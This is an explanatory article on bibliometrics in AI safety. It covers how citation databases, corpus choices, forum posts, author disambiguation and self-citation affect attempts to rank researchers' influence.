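# Citation and quotation counts as measures of influence in AI safety

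## What is counted, and where AI safety's debates took place

A citation count is the number of times other writers refer to an author's work, and a quotation count is the number of times they repeat the author's words. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, people have used these counts to work out which authors changed what others thought or worked on. Some have counted references in research papers, and others links and quotations on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the field's early argument.

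Influence, in this sense, is the difference between what others thought or worked on and what they would have thought or worked on without the author. Nobody can observe the second of these. Suppose ten researchers cite a paper for an argument that three other people published in the same year. The paper has ten citations but may have had no influence, since the researchers would have encountered the argument anyway.

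People can pay attention to research without being influenced by it. For years most academics knew of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but dismissed it as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in the Transformer magazine article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. They continued with their own work. Research can also be used without changing much. A researcher who tests a new model on one of several similar benchmarks would have reached about the same result with another.

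Work can also influence people who disagree with it. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own) with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The critics disputed the interpretation of the evidence in the scheming studies, but without those studies they would have had no paper to write. Setting the agenda is a narrower kind of influence, because it changes what people work on and may not change their beliefs. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, to the sentiments of the AI company Anthropic's leadership and of associated grantmakers. If he is right, this work was steered by jobs and grants, whose influence shows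 up in few citations.

### Citations, links, mentions and quotations

A citation is a formal reference from one work to another, usually in a reference list. It records a writer's decision to list a work, but the writer need not have read it. Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, a review of research on why authors cite, describes a 1983 study by Broadus. A 1975 sociobiology textbook had got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article it cited. Broadus looked at 148 later papers that cited both the textbook and the article, and found that 23 percent of the citing authors made the same mistake. They most likely copied the reference from the textbook.

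A link records that a writer pointed readers to a page. On LessWrong, an incoming link from another post or comment on the site is called a pingback. Adding a link takes a few seconds, and people link to definitions, jokes, posts they think are wrong and their own earlier writing. A mention is any appearance of a person's name in a text, whether or not the writer uses anything the person wrote, so an announcement of a talk counts as much as a page of analysis. A quotation repeats an author's own words with attribution, which shows that the writer thought the wording was worth repeating, sometimes in order to attack it.

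The same influence can be recorded differently depending on what is counted. A blogger who writes "Yudkowsky has a post about this" and links to the post produces one mention and one link, but no citation or quotation. An academic who lists the same post in a bibliography produces a citation. A third writer, whose thinking may have changed the most, absorbed the argument years ago and restates it without naming anyone, which adds nothing to any of the counts.

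Such references can be represented as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node stands for a work or an author, and each arrow runs from the citing node to the cited one. The plain citation count of a work is the number of arrows pointing at it. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of the world's research, describes its data as a directed graph with billions of connections. An arrow needs a node at both ends, which is a serious constraint on counting citations in AI safety.

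### From mailing list to company laboratory

An early venue for AI safety's debates was SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, threats to humanity's survival and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", and the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July of the same year.

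The other early centre was at Oxford. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that would sacrifice everything else to its only goal of making paperclips. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the university in 2005. Bostrom's papers and books belong to academic publishing, where citations have been counted for decades. Yudkowsky wrote mostly for the web, and his best-known works include a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say his writings, including the fan fiction, were formative in their decision to join the field. Citation counts would probably miss much of the fan fiction's influence, because hardly anyone would list it as a reference.

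In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers for a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which also listed Bostrom as a contributor. Yudkowsky's posts there supplied the first material for LessWrong, which opened in early 2009. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, some of the site's first users came from SL4. Members thus moved from one venue to the next, but the texts ended up in separate archives.

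LessWrong has had one long slump. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of its popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak, according to the history of the site on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A new team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017. Anyone who counts only LessWrong posts therefore has little data for the mid-2010s, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI safety to a wide public.

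Some technical discussion had meanwhile moved to the Agent Foundations Forum, established around 2015. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it, with a beta version in July 2018 and an official launch on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. Its organisers thought that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a forum with immediate publication and reader ratings was now more promising. *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that by 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, although only 50 to 100 members could post without review. Every post there also appears automatically on LessWrong, so anyone who collects data from both sites without merging the copies will count the same links twice.

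AI safety work also began at companies and universities, alongside the forums. DeepMind employed some alignment researchers in the early 2010s, as OpenAI did later, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Much of the technical work now appears on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, mainly for the sake of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

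The move to arXiv made the field's citations easier to count, because papers there have ordinary reference lists. From around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI made counting harder by restricting what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts for unflattering implications. Some researchers outside the universities also see little reason to publish formally. When Krueger asked why, one reason he heard was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These researchers learn from one another through conversation and internal documents, which public counts don't include.

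### Why citation databases miss the blog posts

OpenAlex is a good test case because it is the largest open database and explains its methods. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, its records come from agencies where publishers register articles and datasets, such as Crossref and DataCite, and from institutional and national repositories. A LessWrong post normally passes through none of these, so it has no record and no node in the citation graph.

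According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, OpenAlex takes a paper's reference list from the source record, or from the PDF if the paper is open access. It then tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, first by DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) and otherwise by title and similar details. In the documentation's words, "references to unknown works are dropped", so when an arXiv paper cites a LessWrong post, OpenAlex records neither the post nor the citation. OpenAlex held about 322 million works in mid-2026, but the gap is in the kind of document it takes in.

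Web of Science and Scopus, the main commercial databases, do somewhat better on this point because they keep references to works outside their own indexes. In *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, Culbert, Hobert, Jahn and colleagues (2024) looked at publications that all three databases share. Per publication, Web of Science counted on average 6.4 references that OpenAlex did not capture, and Scopus 6.2. Someone with a subscription could in principle search those references for forum addresses. However, the commercial databases contain fewer citing papers. According to OpenAlex's own comparison, made when it held 263 million works, each had fewer than 100 million.

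Google Scholar, by contrast, crawls the web and can include a post if its software classifies the page as scholarly. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a January 2023 post about the lack of an easy way to cite the forums in papers, the writer of gwern.net explained that a few hidden tags in the page code had got his essays indexed. The EA Forum was indexed partly by accident. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* found only about 48 links from the forum, and some of the listings had the wrong titles. Many of the forum's authors also write under pseudonyms, which makes it hard to count their posts together with the papers they publish under their own names. Because the sample is so small and Google does not disclose how it is selected, it is a poor basis for ranking people.

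Works that are in a database can still be split across several records. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of that database's strengths and faults, found two records for a single *Nature* article, one with 3,729 citations and the other with 66,550. The journal's site listed 3,473. An argument that appears as a forum post, then as an arXiv paper and then in conference proceedings could be split in the same way.

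Most of these faults lower the apparent standing of people who argued in posts, relative to people who made similar arguments in papers and books.

### Debt or persuasion

Even if the databases were perfect, it would be unclear what a high count meant, because that depends on why authors cite. The information scientist Blaise Cronin expressed the hopeful view by calling citations "frozen footprints" from which a reader can work out who passed by and in which direction. Cronin (1981), in *The Need for a Theory of Citing*, also thought the field lacked an account of how the footprints got there. Two accounts have dominated since.

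The older one rests on the work of the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists publish their findings for others to use and expect recognition in return, which citations provide. Merton held that training and peer review keep authors honest about whose work they used, and that scientists judge work without regard to who produced it. If so, a high count means that many authors used the work and found it valuable. The author's fame should not raise the count, and authors should rarely fail to cite work they used.

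Nigel Gilbert proposed the rival account in a 1977 article, "Referencing as Persuasion". He argued that authors need to convince readers, so they cite work that their intended audience already considers important and correct. They cite some respected papers to "shine in their reflected glory", even when those papers have little to do with the content. On this view, a high count shows that many authors expected their readers to respect the work, even if those authors learned the idea elsewhere.

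The contrast is unusually sharp in AI safety. A student might become convinced by LessWrong posts that advanced AI could be dangerous, and later need a reference for that claim in a machine learning paper. The student would cite the posts according to Merton's account, but *Superintelligence*, by an Oxford professor, according to Gilbert's, because the reviewers may think poorly of the forum. Krueger has written that certain claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are confident and ignorant.

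Tests have found problems with both accounts. In the evidence Nicolaisen reviews, the most damaging result for Merton's side comes from the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts. In 1986 they took 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and reconstructed the bibliography each would have needed to acknowledge the influences visible in its text. Together the papers needed at least 719 references but contained 216, or 30 percent. The estimate depends on two readers' judgement of what counts as an influence, but the gap is too wide to explain by a few careless authors.

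Two studies count against the strong form of Gilbert's view, that citing is mostly name-dropping. Moed and Garfield reasoned in 2003 that if authors cite mainly to borrow authority, authoritative references should be the last they drop when a reference list is short. In all four research fields studied, the share of such references fell as the lists got shorter. White found in 2004 that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favour the less famous. Both studies covered established disciplines, though, and did not test the student's choice between a forum post and a university press book.

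Many citation analysts reply that citation totals can be informative even when individual reference lists are poor. Henry Small asked in 1987 whether references can serve "statistically, in the aggregate, as an indicator of influence". They can if omissions are close to random, because random omissions lower everyone's count at about the same rate. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole assumed in 1972 that omissions were random, at least for the less influential works that authors leave out. This assumption looks weak in AI safety. OpenAlex misses forum posts as a class, and an author writing for sceptical reviewers has a reason to leave out the same posts, so counting more papers makes the totals more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

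## Choosing the texts to count

Anyone counting references must first choose a corpus, the set of texts to search. The corpus determines whose references count and often who can receive them. If a study collects only conference papers, it ignores every reference made by a LessWrong user who has never written such a paper. If the study also discards references to works outside the corpus, as OpenAlex does, that user cannot appear in the ranking.

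People who have mapped AI safety have chosen texts by hand, by keyword or classifier, by following citations out from a few starting works, or by taking everything from certain venues. Many have combined these methods.

### Picking by hand

A person who knows the field can recognise a relevant text whatever words it uses and wherever it appeared, but a corpus chosen this way reflects what that person happens to know.

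Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used 3,550 papers to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected the other 1,780 papers by hand, taking 383 from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and 1,397 from 35 labs and institutes and from individual researchers.

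The study acknowledges that new safety research often appears first on blogs such as LessWrong. It left out blog posts because they "usually do not have useful associated metadata", such as the abstracts needed for its analysis of titles and abstracts. This was a practical decision, not a judgement that posts matter less. The study also acknowledges that its corpus may suffer from selection bias and may miss what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The earlier review covered only peer-reviewed work, so it also left out arXiv preprints.

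The rule affects individuals unevenly. The list of institutes includes MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom could enter through their employers, but Yudkowsky's posts could not. Independent researchers could enter only if an earlier survey had named them or one of the listed institutes had published their work.

### Keywords and classifiers

Keyword search takes less work and is easier to repeat. The analyst writes a list of terms and collects every text with one of them in its title or abstract. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) tested this method on the broader task of finding any AI research. Their list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms found only half of the papers from top AI conferences, when it should have found nearly all of them.

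They also compared keyword search with three other automatic methods on 72 million publications. Together, the four methods selected 5 million of these as AI research, but only about 595,000 were selected by all four. The share of selected papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35 to 44 percent across the methods. The choice of method presumably affects individual authors' figures much more than a country's share.

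Keywords also go out of date. Schoeberl and colleagues note that the terms most typical of AI research in 2022 differ from those of 2012. AI safety's vocabulary has changed too. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky called his goal "Friendly AI", so a search for "AI alignment" could easily miss the texts that started the discussion.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts as relevant or irrelevant. Some studies use one to filter the results of a keyword search. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started from 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords and had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find AI safety articles among the world's research.

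According to ETO's *Documentation* of its corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. The developers then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which matched keywords or dates, to label a larger set automatically, and trained the classifier on those labels. Compared with the staff's labels, its precision was 73.1 percent and its recall 79.8 percent. This means that staff had marked about 27 of every 100 articles it selected as not relevant, and that it missed about 20 of every 100 they had marked as relevant.

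A better program would only partly solve this, because people using the same written definition also disagree about how to label articles. Other researchers at the university independently labelled 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first reader on 75 percent of them.

### Growing a corpus from seed papers

Following citations can turn up papers that use none of the expected words. The analyst starts from a seed set of known works and adds works that cite them or that they cite. A former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety used this method to build a database of the field's papers since 2020. The trader asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find as many AI safety papers as it could and added existing lists, which gave about 350 papers. The trader then collected the about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude kept about 3,000 that it confidently classified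 as AI safety, then read and summarised them. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

The collection's maker warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, leans towards the seed papers it started from, and probably lacks papers from 2020 and 2021. The last gap is likely because the search looks for papers that cite the seeds, and these are mostly newer than the seeds themselves. If most of the seeds date from 2023, a paper from 2020 has almost no chance of getting in unless someone adds it by hand. An analyst who wants the older literature also has to follow the seeds' reference lists.

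The threshold of three creates another problem for ranking authors. Each of the 3,000 papers cites at least three of the 350 seeds, so the seeds receive at least 9,000 citations, or about 26 each on average. Papers outside the seed set have no guaranteed minimum. A citation ranking within this corpus would therefore favour authors whose papers Claude and the existing lists happened to supply as seeds. The trader built the database to help researchers find papers and datasets, and the inflated counts do little harm for that purpose.

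### A map of alignment research from 2022

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used all of these methods and, unusually, put forum posts and papers on the same map. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because its data end in the first half of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The team collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment. To find the papers, they started with the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which Riedel and Deibel had compiled by 2020, and added papers from other reading lists and a newsletter. They also gathered 23 books, more than 1,300 pieces from blogs and personal websites, interview transcripts, wiki entries, and about 28,250 LessWrong posts for comparison.

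The analysis of the field, however, used only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, leaving out the books and Yudkowsky's personal website. Kirchner and colleagues thought this was unlikely to cause a strong bias, because authors often cross-post or announce their blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. This is reasonable for the years after the forum opened in 2018, but less so for the debates of the 2000s.

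To group the texts, the team used a language model that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. If a forum post had no abstract, they used its first two to five paragraphs. This avoided the main obstacle that later led Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh to leave out blog posts. A standard algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters. The team chose the number of clusters and acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. They named the clusters by looking at who wrote most in each, then checked the names against the most common words.

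| Cluster | Texts | Most prolific authors (number of texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment: AI systems that act in an environment | 567 | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29) |
| Alignment foundations: basic concepts and theory | 988 | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94) |
| Tool alignment: systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14) |
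| AI governance | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) |
| Value alignment: learning what people want | 670 | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29) |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 texts from the two sources, so the figures are best read as approximate.

These lists rank authors by output, not influence. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, with 239 texts in total, but that count doesn't show whether anyone read them or changed their mind because of them. Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, leads the first cluster with 55 papers that met the inclusion rule. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky is in the top five of any cluster.

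Output was also very unequal. Kirchner and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all authors write the same number of texts and approaches 1 if a single author writes everything. For n authors, where author i wrote xᵢ texts and the average is x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

For example, if three authors write one text each and a fourth writes nine, the differences add up to 48 and the denominator is 96, so G is 0.5. In alignment foundations, the five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 texts, or 45 percent. A count of links within that cluster would therefore largely reflect whom a few people chose to link to.

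The team turned to a classifier because the number of arXiv papers in their data dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that their collection was missing recent papers, not that the field had shrunk, since they had started from a 2020 bibliography. They trained the classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers apart from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. They then ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above 75 percent. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original collection, and the drop disappeared.

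The classifier's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.75, meaning that it scores a random alignment paper above a random merely cited paper three times out of four, compared with one in two for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues called this good performance, and the classifier reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics. It still seems weak for the job, because most papers in the section are not about alignment. If 5 percent of them were, and the classifier wrongly accepted 5 percent of the rest, nearly half of the papers it selected would not be about alignment, even if it found every relevant one.

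The training examples had a less obvious flaw. The classifier learned to treat a paper as irrelevant if alignment researchers cited it but nobody had put it in the alignment collection. These papers likely include some of the outside work that alignment researchers relied on most.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Including every paper from a venue avoids having to choose which authors or labs to count. Researchers must still decide which papers are about safety, and that decision can make the field appear many times larger or smaller.

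In 2026 a small team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, although NeurIPS 2026 was not yet included. The team defined AI safety narrowly, as misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, and put fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability into other categories.

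ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. In ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles had American authors. These were 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or 24 times the conference count.

The difference comes partly from searching far more venues and partly from the definition. ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. This includes research on explainability, unwanted bias and robustness (how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs). No definition of the field is neutral. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 conference papers, puts reliability and explainability in a separate category because both safety and ethics researchers claim them.

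A broad definition may not include more of the work that shaped the debate. ETO's rules normally exclude research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or discuss public policy are less likely to qualify. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) would probably fail on two of these grounds, although Dafoe was the second most prolific author in the governance cluster of 2022. An article on how widespread AI use might destabilise governments would also be excluded, because the effect is too indirect.

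The two corpora also give very different impressions of which institutions do the most work. In ETO's data the leaders are Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Among the organisations that led safety papers in the conference team's data, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, comes first with 48, followed by the Canadian AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The lists are not strictly comparable, because the conference team searched only for organisations and funders that it had listed in advance as connected with safety.

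The contrast is even sharper for theoretical research. Alignment foundations was the largest cluster on the 2022 map, with 988 texts. The conference team's nearest category, agent foundations, has 27 papers out of 2,328. The categories and years do not match exactly, but the gap is too large to be explained by labelling. Theorists such as Garrabrant and Demski published mainly on the Alignment Forum, so they barely appear in a conference corpus.

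Percentages can also mislead. ETO put safety at about 2 percent of AI research, less than half the share in the conference count, even though it defines safety much more broadly. Its figure is lower because ETO divides by all AI articles in its database, including much applied work that these conferences would never publish.

### How forum posts become countable

A forum post can enter some of these corpora if an academic search engine indexes it. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, but LessWrong also carries personal essays and meetup announcements. The search engine also needs each article's title, author and date, which gwern.net supplies in hidden tags.

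Google Scholar's guidelines have separate requirements for a text's own references. The software looks for a numbered list of formal citations, without commentary, under a heading such as "References". Forum authors mostly link from a phrase within a sentence. Google Scholar may therefore list a post, and count citations to it, without adding to the counts of the texts it links to.

LessWrong's team has considered trying to change this, and asked in *what are the requirements for being citable* what it would take for Google Scholar and Wikipedia to accept posts as valid sources. One author replied that Google Scholar had already indexed the Alignment Forum version of at least one post, but listed no citations to it.

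The number of posts in Google Scholar's index is hard to measure. A commenter searched for everything from the EA Forum's web address and found about 48 links, but Google Scholar warns that such totals are usually estimates based on a small part of the index, so the real number could be quite different. It recommends searching for several dozen titles one by one.

Authors who want their work counted can move a forum post to arXiv. The paper then appears in Google Scholar, reaches people who follow arXiv's listings and can collect citations, which attract more readers. Scott Garrabrant wrote a forum post about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He and others spent about a hundred more hours turning it into an arXiv paper, which received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more later. Much of the idea was already in the post, but a database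 that doesn't cover the forum counts only the paper's citations.

The hundred hours are not unusual. Another researcher spent less than 20 hours writing a post and 89 hours converting it, and a co-author put in at least 20 more. arXiv can also reject the submission. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, submitted a printout of one of his posts, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a "blog post", then rejected a properly typeset version. Steven Byrnes had the same experience with a series of posts on brain-like AI, which he put on another repository instead. Byrnes was the second most prolific author in the value alignment cluster, so a corpus limited to arXiv would understate even his output.

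The posts that reach arXiv are therefore a selected group. They tend to look like papers already, and their authors have the time or money to convert them. Some forum users doubt that the effort is worthwhile, and one guessed that a good post gets about ten times as many readers as the same work would as an academic paper. If that is right, moving a post to arXiv can greatly increase an author's citation count without many more people learning about the idea.

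### Checking a corpus

The first safeguard is to publish the inclusion rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it. That includes the sources, the dates, any keywords or instructions to a language model, and the cut-off score, along with the resulting list of texts. The conference team released its instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so a reader who finds a paper missing from the list can check whether the model rejected it or the conferences never accepted it.

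The analyst can then repeat the count on a wider corpus and see whose rank changes. ETO's *Documentation* for an add-on to OpenAlex describes how to attach its AI safety labels to OpenAlex's records, so an analyst who has counted citations in a few hundred papers can rerun the count on tens of thousands. The add-on doesn't include forum posts, which are the more important addition for AI safety. Kirchner and colleagues' public dataset is a starting point for the years up to 2022. A fall from third place to fortieth shows that an author's high rank depended on the original corpus, while an author who stays near the top in both counts probably did not get there because of the choice of texts.

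Kirchner and colleagues ran a check of this kind by adding the 4,621 papers, and found that their five clusters kept their shape. That supports the division into topics, but it doesn't test the lists of authors, which could change a great deal even if the clusters stayed the same.

The easiest check requires no data. Before counting, the analyst lists ten or twenty people whom participants in the debate regard as important and checks whether the rule would include each person's best-known work. The conference corpus would exclude *Superintelligence* because it is a book and appeared in 2014, and Yudkowsky's early posts because of both their venue and their date. It would also exclude most of Armstrong's 239 texts, which belong to clusters that appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum. These names should appear next to the ranking so that readers do not mistake an author's absence from the corpus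 for a lack of influence.

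## Building the graph and scoring authors

After choosing the texts, the analyst builds a citation graph from their references and uses it to score authors. The analyst collects the references, merges different versions of each work and different names for each person, dates each citation, marks self-citations, and totals the results for each author's works. Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, if the analyst hasn't matched a pseudonym to its owner, the owner's links to their own posts look like links from someone else.

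### Collecting the references

Citation data for papers usually comes from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) used Semantic Scholar to build a citation graph of 2,976,125 arXiv papers. It kept only references with an arXiv identifier, which excluded every reference to a book or forum post.

The most common error at this step is losing references, which leaves many works that seem to cite nothing. Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues (2019) searched the full text of arXiv papers for the identifiers of other arXiv papers. They found 6.7 million citations, but 31 percent of the papers neither cited another arXiv paper nor were cited by one, probably because many papers cite work published elsewhere.

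OpenAlex's missing references are harder to predict. In late 2025, 64 percent of its records had no references, according to the study *OpenAlex*. Some of these documents have no reference list, but the manual for the statistics program R lists nine works, and OpenAlex had none of them. For another article, it had five out of nine. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* points out that OpenAlex also did not supply the complete text of references, so an analyst could not try a better matching program on them. An analyst would do well to compare twenty or so reference lists with the papers themselves before going further.

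On a forum, the references are hyperlinks. LessWrong provides posts and comments in a machine-readable format, and the *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to request them with their authors and dates. A ready-made collection, *lesswrong 260509*, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments but leaves out the brief notes that LessWrong calls shortform.

A program then extracts the links and keeps those that point to a work in the graph. The usual mistake is to attach a link to the wrong text. The address of a comment contains the address of the post above it, so a program that doesn't distinguish the two credits the post's author with links to other people's comments. A sign of this mistake is an open thread or short announcement with far more incoming links than its content would merit.

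### Merging the versions of a work

Many works exist in several versions, whose citations need to be combined. Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, matched published papers to their earlier arXiv versions. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, merged records that had similar titles and the same first author. If the analyst misses a pair, the work appears twice in the ranking, with its citations split between the two entries.

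Matching by title can also merge separate works. The titles of Steven Byrnes's posts on brain-like AI all begin with "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", so a loose rule could treat the series as one work. A surprisingly high count and several dates on one record are signs of this error.

Matching forum posts by the identifying code in their web addresses is safer than matching them by title, because a post has the same code on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. This doesn't help when an author has turned a post into a paper with a new title and additional co-authors, as Garrabrant did with his post on Goodhart's law. The analyst then has to find the pair by hand and decide whether the co-authors should share credit for links to the original post.

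### Merging the names of a person

Databases give each author an identifier, but matching papers to people often requires guesswork. Wrong guesses can split one person's papers across several identifiers or lump several people's papers under one.

Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared the databases OpenAlex and Dimensions with the publication records of 30 institutions. Among the researchers Porter could match, OpenAlex had split 35.1 percent across multiple profiles, and Dimensions 19.6 percent. Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, so the comparison may not be neutral, but examples of the problem are easy to find. OpenAlex's homepage suggested the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin as a sample search, and *OpenAlex* found her work spread over three profiles.

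Splitting is a particular problem for a young field, because OpenAlex often creates a new identifier for an author's latest papers. Porter looked at works that Dimensions had added in the year to September 2026 for researchers whose earlier records were reliable. OpenAlex credited only 79 percent of these works to the same researcher. Most of the others were under identifiers less than a year old, nearly all of which had three works or fewer. In a ranking, an established researcher whose record is split this way may also appear as a newcomer with the same name and one or two well-cited papers.

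Lumping produces profiles with careers that no single person could have had. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications and an h-index of 254, meaning that 254 of them had at least 254 citations each. Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers with more than 40 institutions each, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. Another warning sign is when two identifiers matched to the same researcher appear on one paper's author list. At least one of them must belong to someone else, usually a co-author with the same surname.

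*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) explains that lumping different authors together concentrates credit, while splitting one author into several disperses it. Both errors are especially common with Chinese names, so an AI safety ranking that relies on a database's identifiers will probably be less accurate for Chinese researchers than for others.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, shows how to rejoin some split author records. It started from OpenAlex's identifiers and merged those that shared an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. Where a record had no usable identifier, it used the surname and first initial. The ORCID step produced several thousand merges. A further check of prolific authors with the same name found 164 possible remaining splits, but merging them all would have added at most about 123 links to a network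 of 83,035. These possible splits therefore make little difference to the network as a whole, although a single split can still halve one person's count.

Few forum accounts show an ORCID, and a program that compares names would not connect Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, with his LessWrong username, So8res. The analyst needs a hand-made list of pseudonyms, which should include only those whose owners have publicly linked them to their real names.

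### Dating the arrows and marking self-citations

Each arrow takes the date of the citing work. The analyst can then count only the citations each work received in, say, its first five years, so that older works don't benefit from having had more time to be cited.

Publication dates are often wrong. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) compared OpenAlex with data from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science. The publication years differed for 162 of 463 papers, and checks against other databases supported Clarivate's years. Wrong dates can make an arrow appear to point from an older work to a newer one. *Biblioranking fundamental physics* (2018) deleted such arrows because older papers tend to have high PageRank scores, and a mistaken arrow can pass a large part of such a score to a recent paper.

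On a forum, a link from an older post to a newer one may be genuine. *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks* (2009) notes that authors can update hyperlinks after publication but not citations. For example, someone who wrote a LessWrong post in 2020 can add a link to a 2024 reply. The analyst can include that link in a plain count and leave it out of PageRank.

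The next step is to mark every arrow from an author to their own earlier work. Self-citation is legitimate, but it isn't evidence of influence on anyone else. If an author's rank falls steeply when these arrows are removed, their count relied on self-citation. When LessWrong published *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, a list of its most-linked posts, one commenter expected all of their own posts to drop out if self-links didn't count.

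Self-citations in co-authored papers can be excluded in two ways. Suppose Ann and Bob write a paper that cites an earlier one by Ann and Carol. A strict rule discards the whole citation because Ann co-wrote both papers. A looser rule discards only Ann's citation of herself, so Carol still receives one from Bob. The strict rule is safer if close collaborators cite one another out of habit, but it also discards some citations that reflect real influence.

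### Adding up works into authors

The analyst now has citation counts for works and needs counts for people. With full counting, each co-author receives all of a work's citations. With fractional counting, the co-authors divide them equally. If work w has c_w citations and n_w authors, then an author's totals are

full count = Σ c_w

fractional count = Σ c_w / n_w

where both sums run over the author's works.

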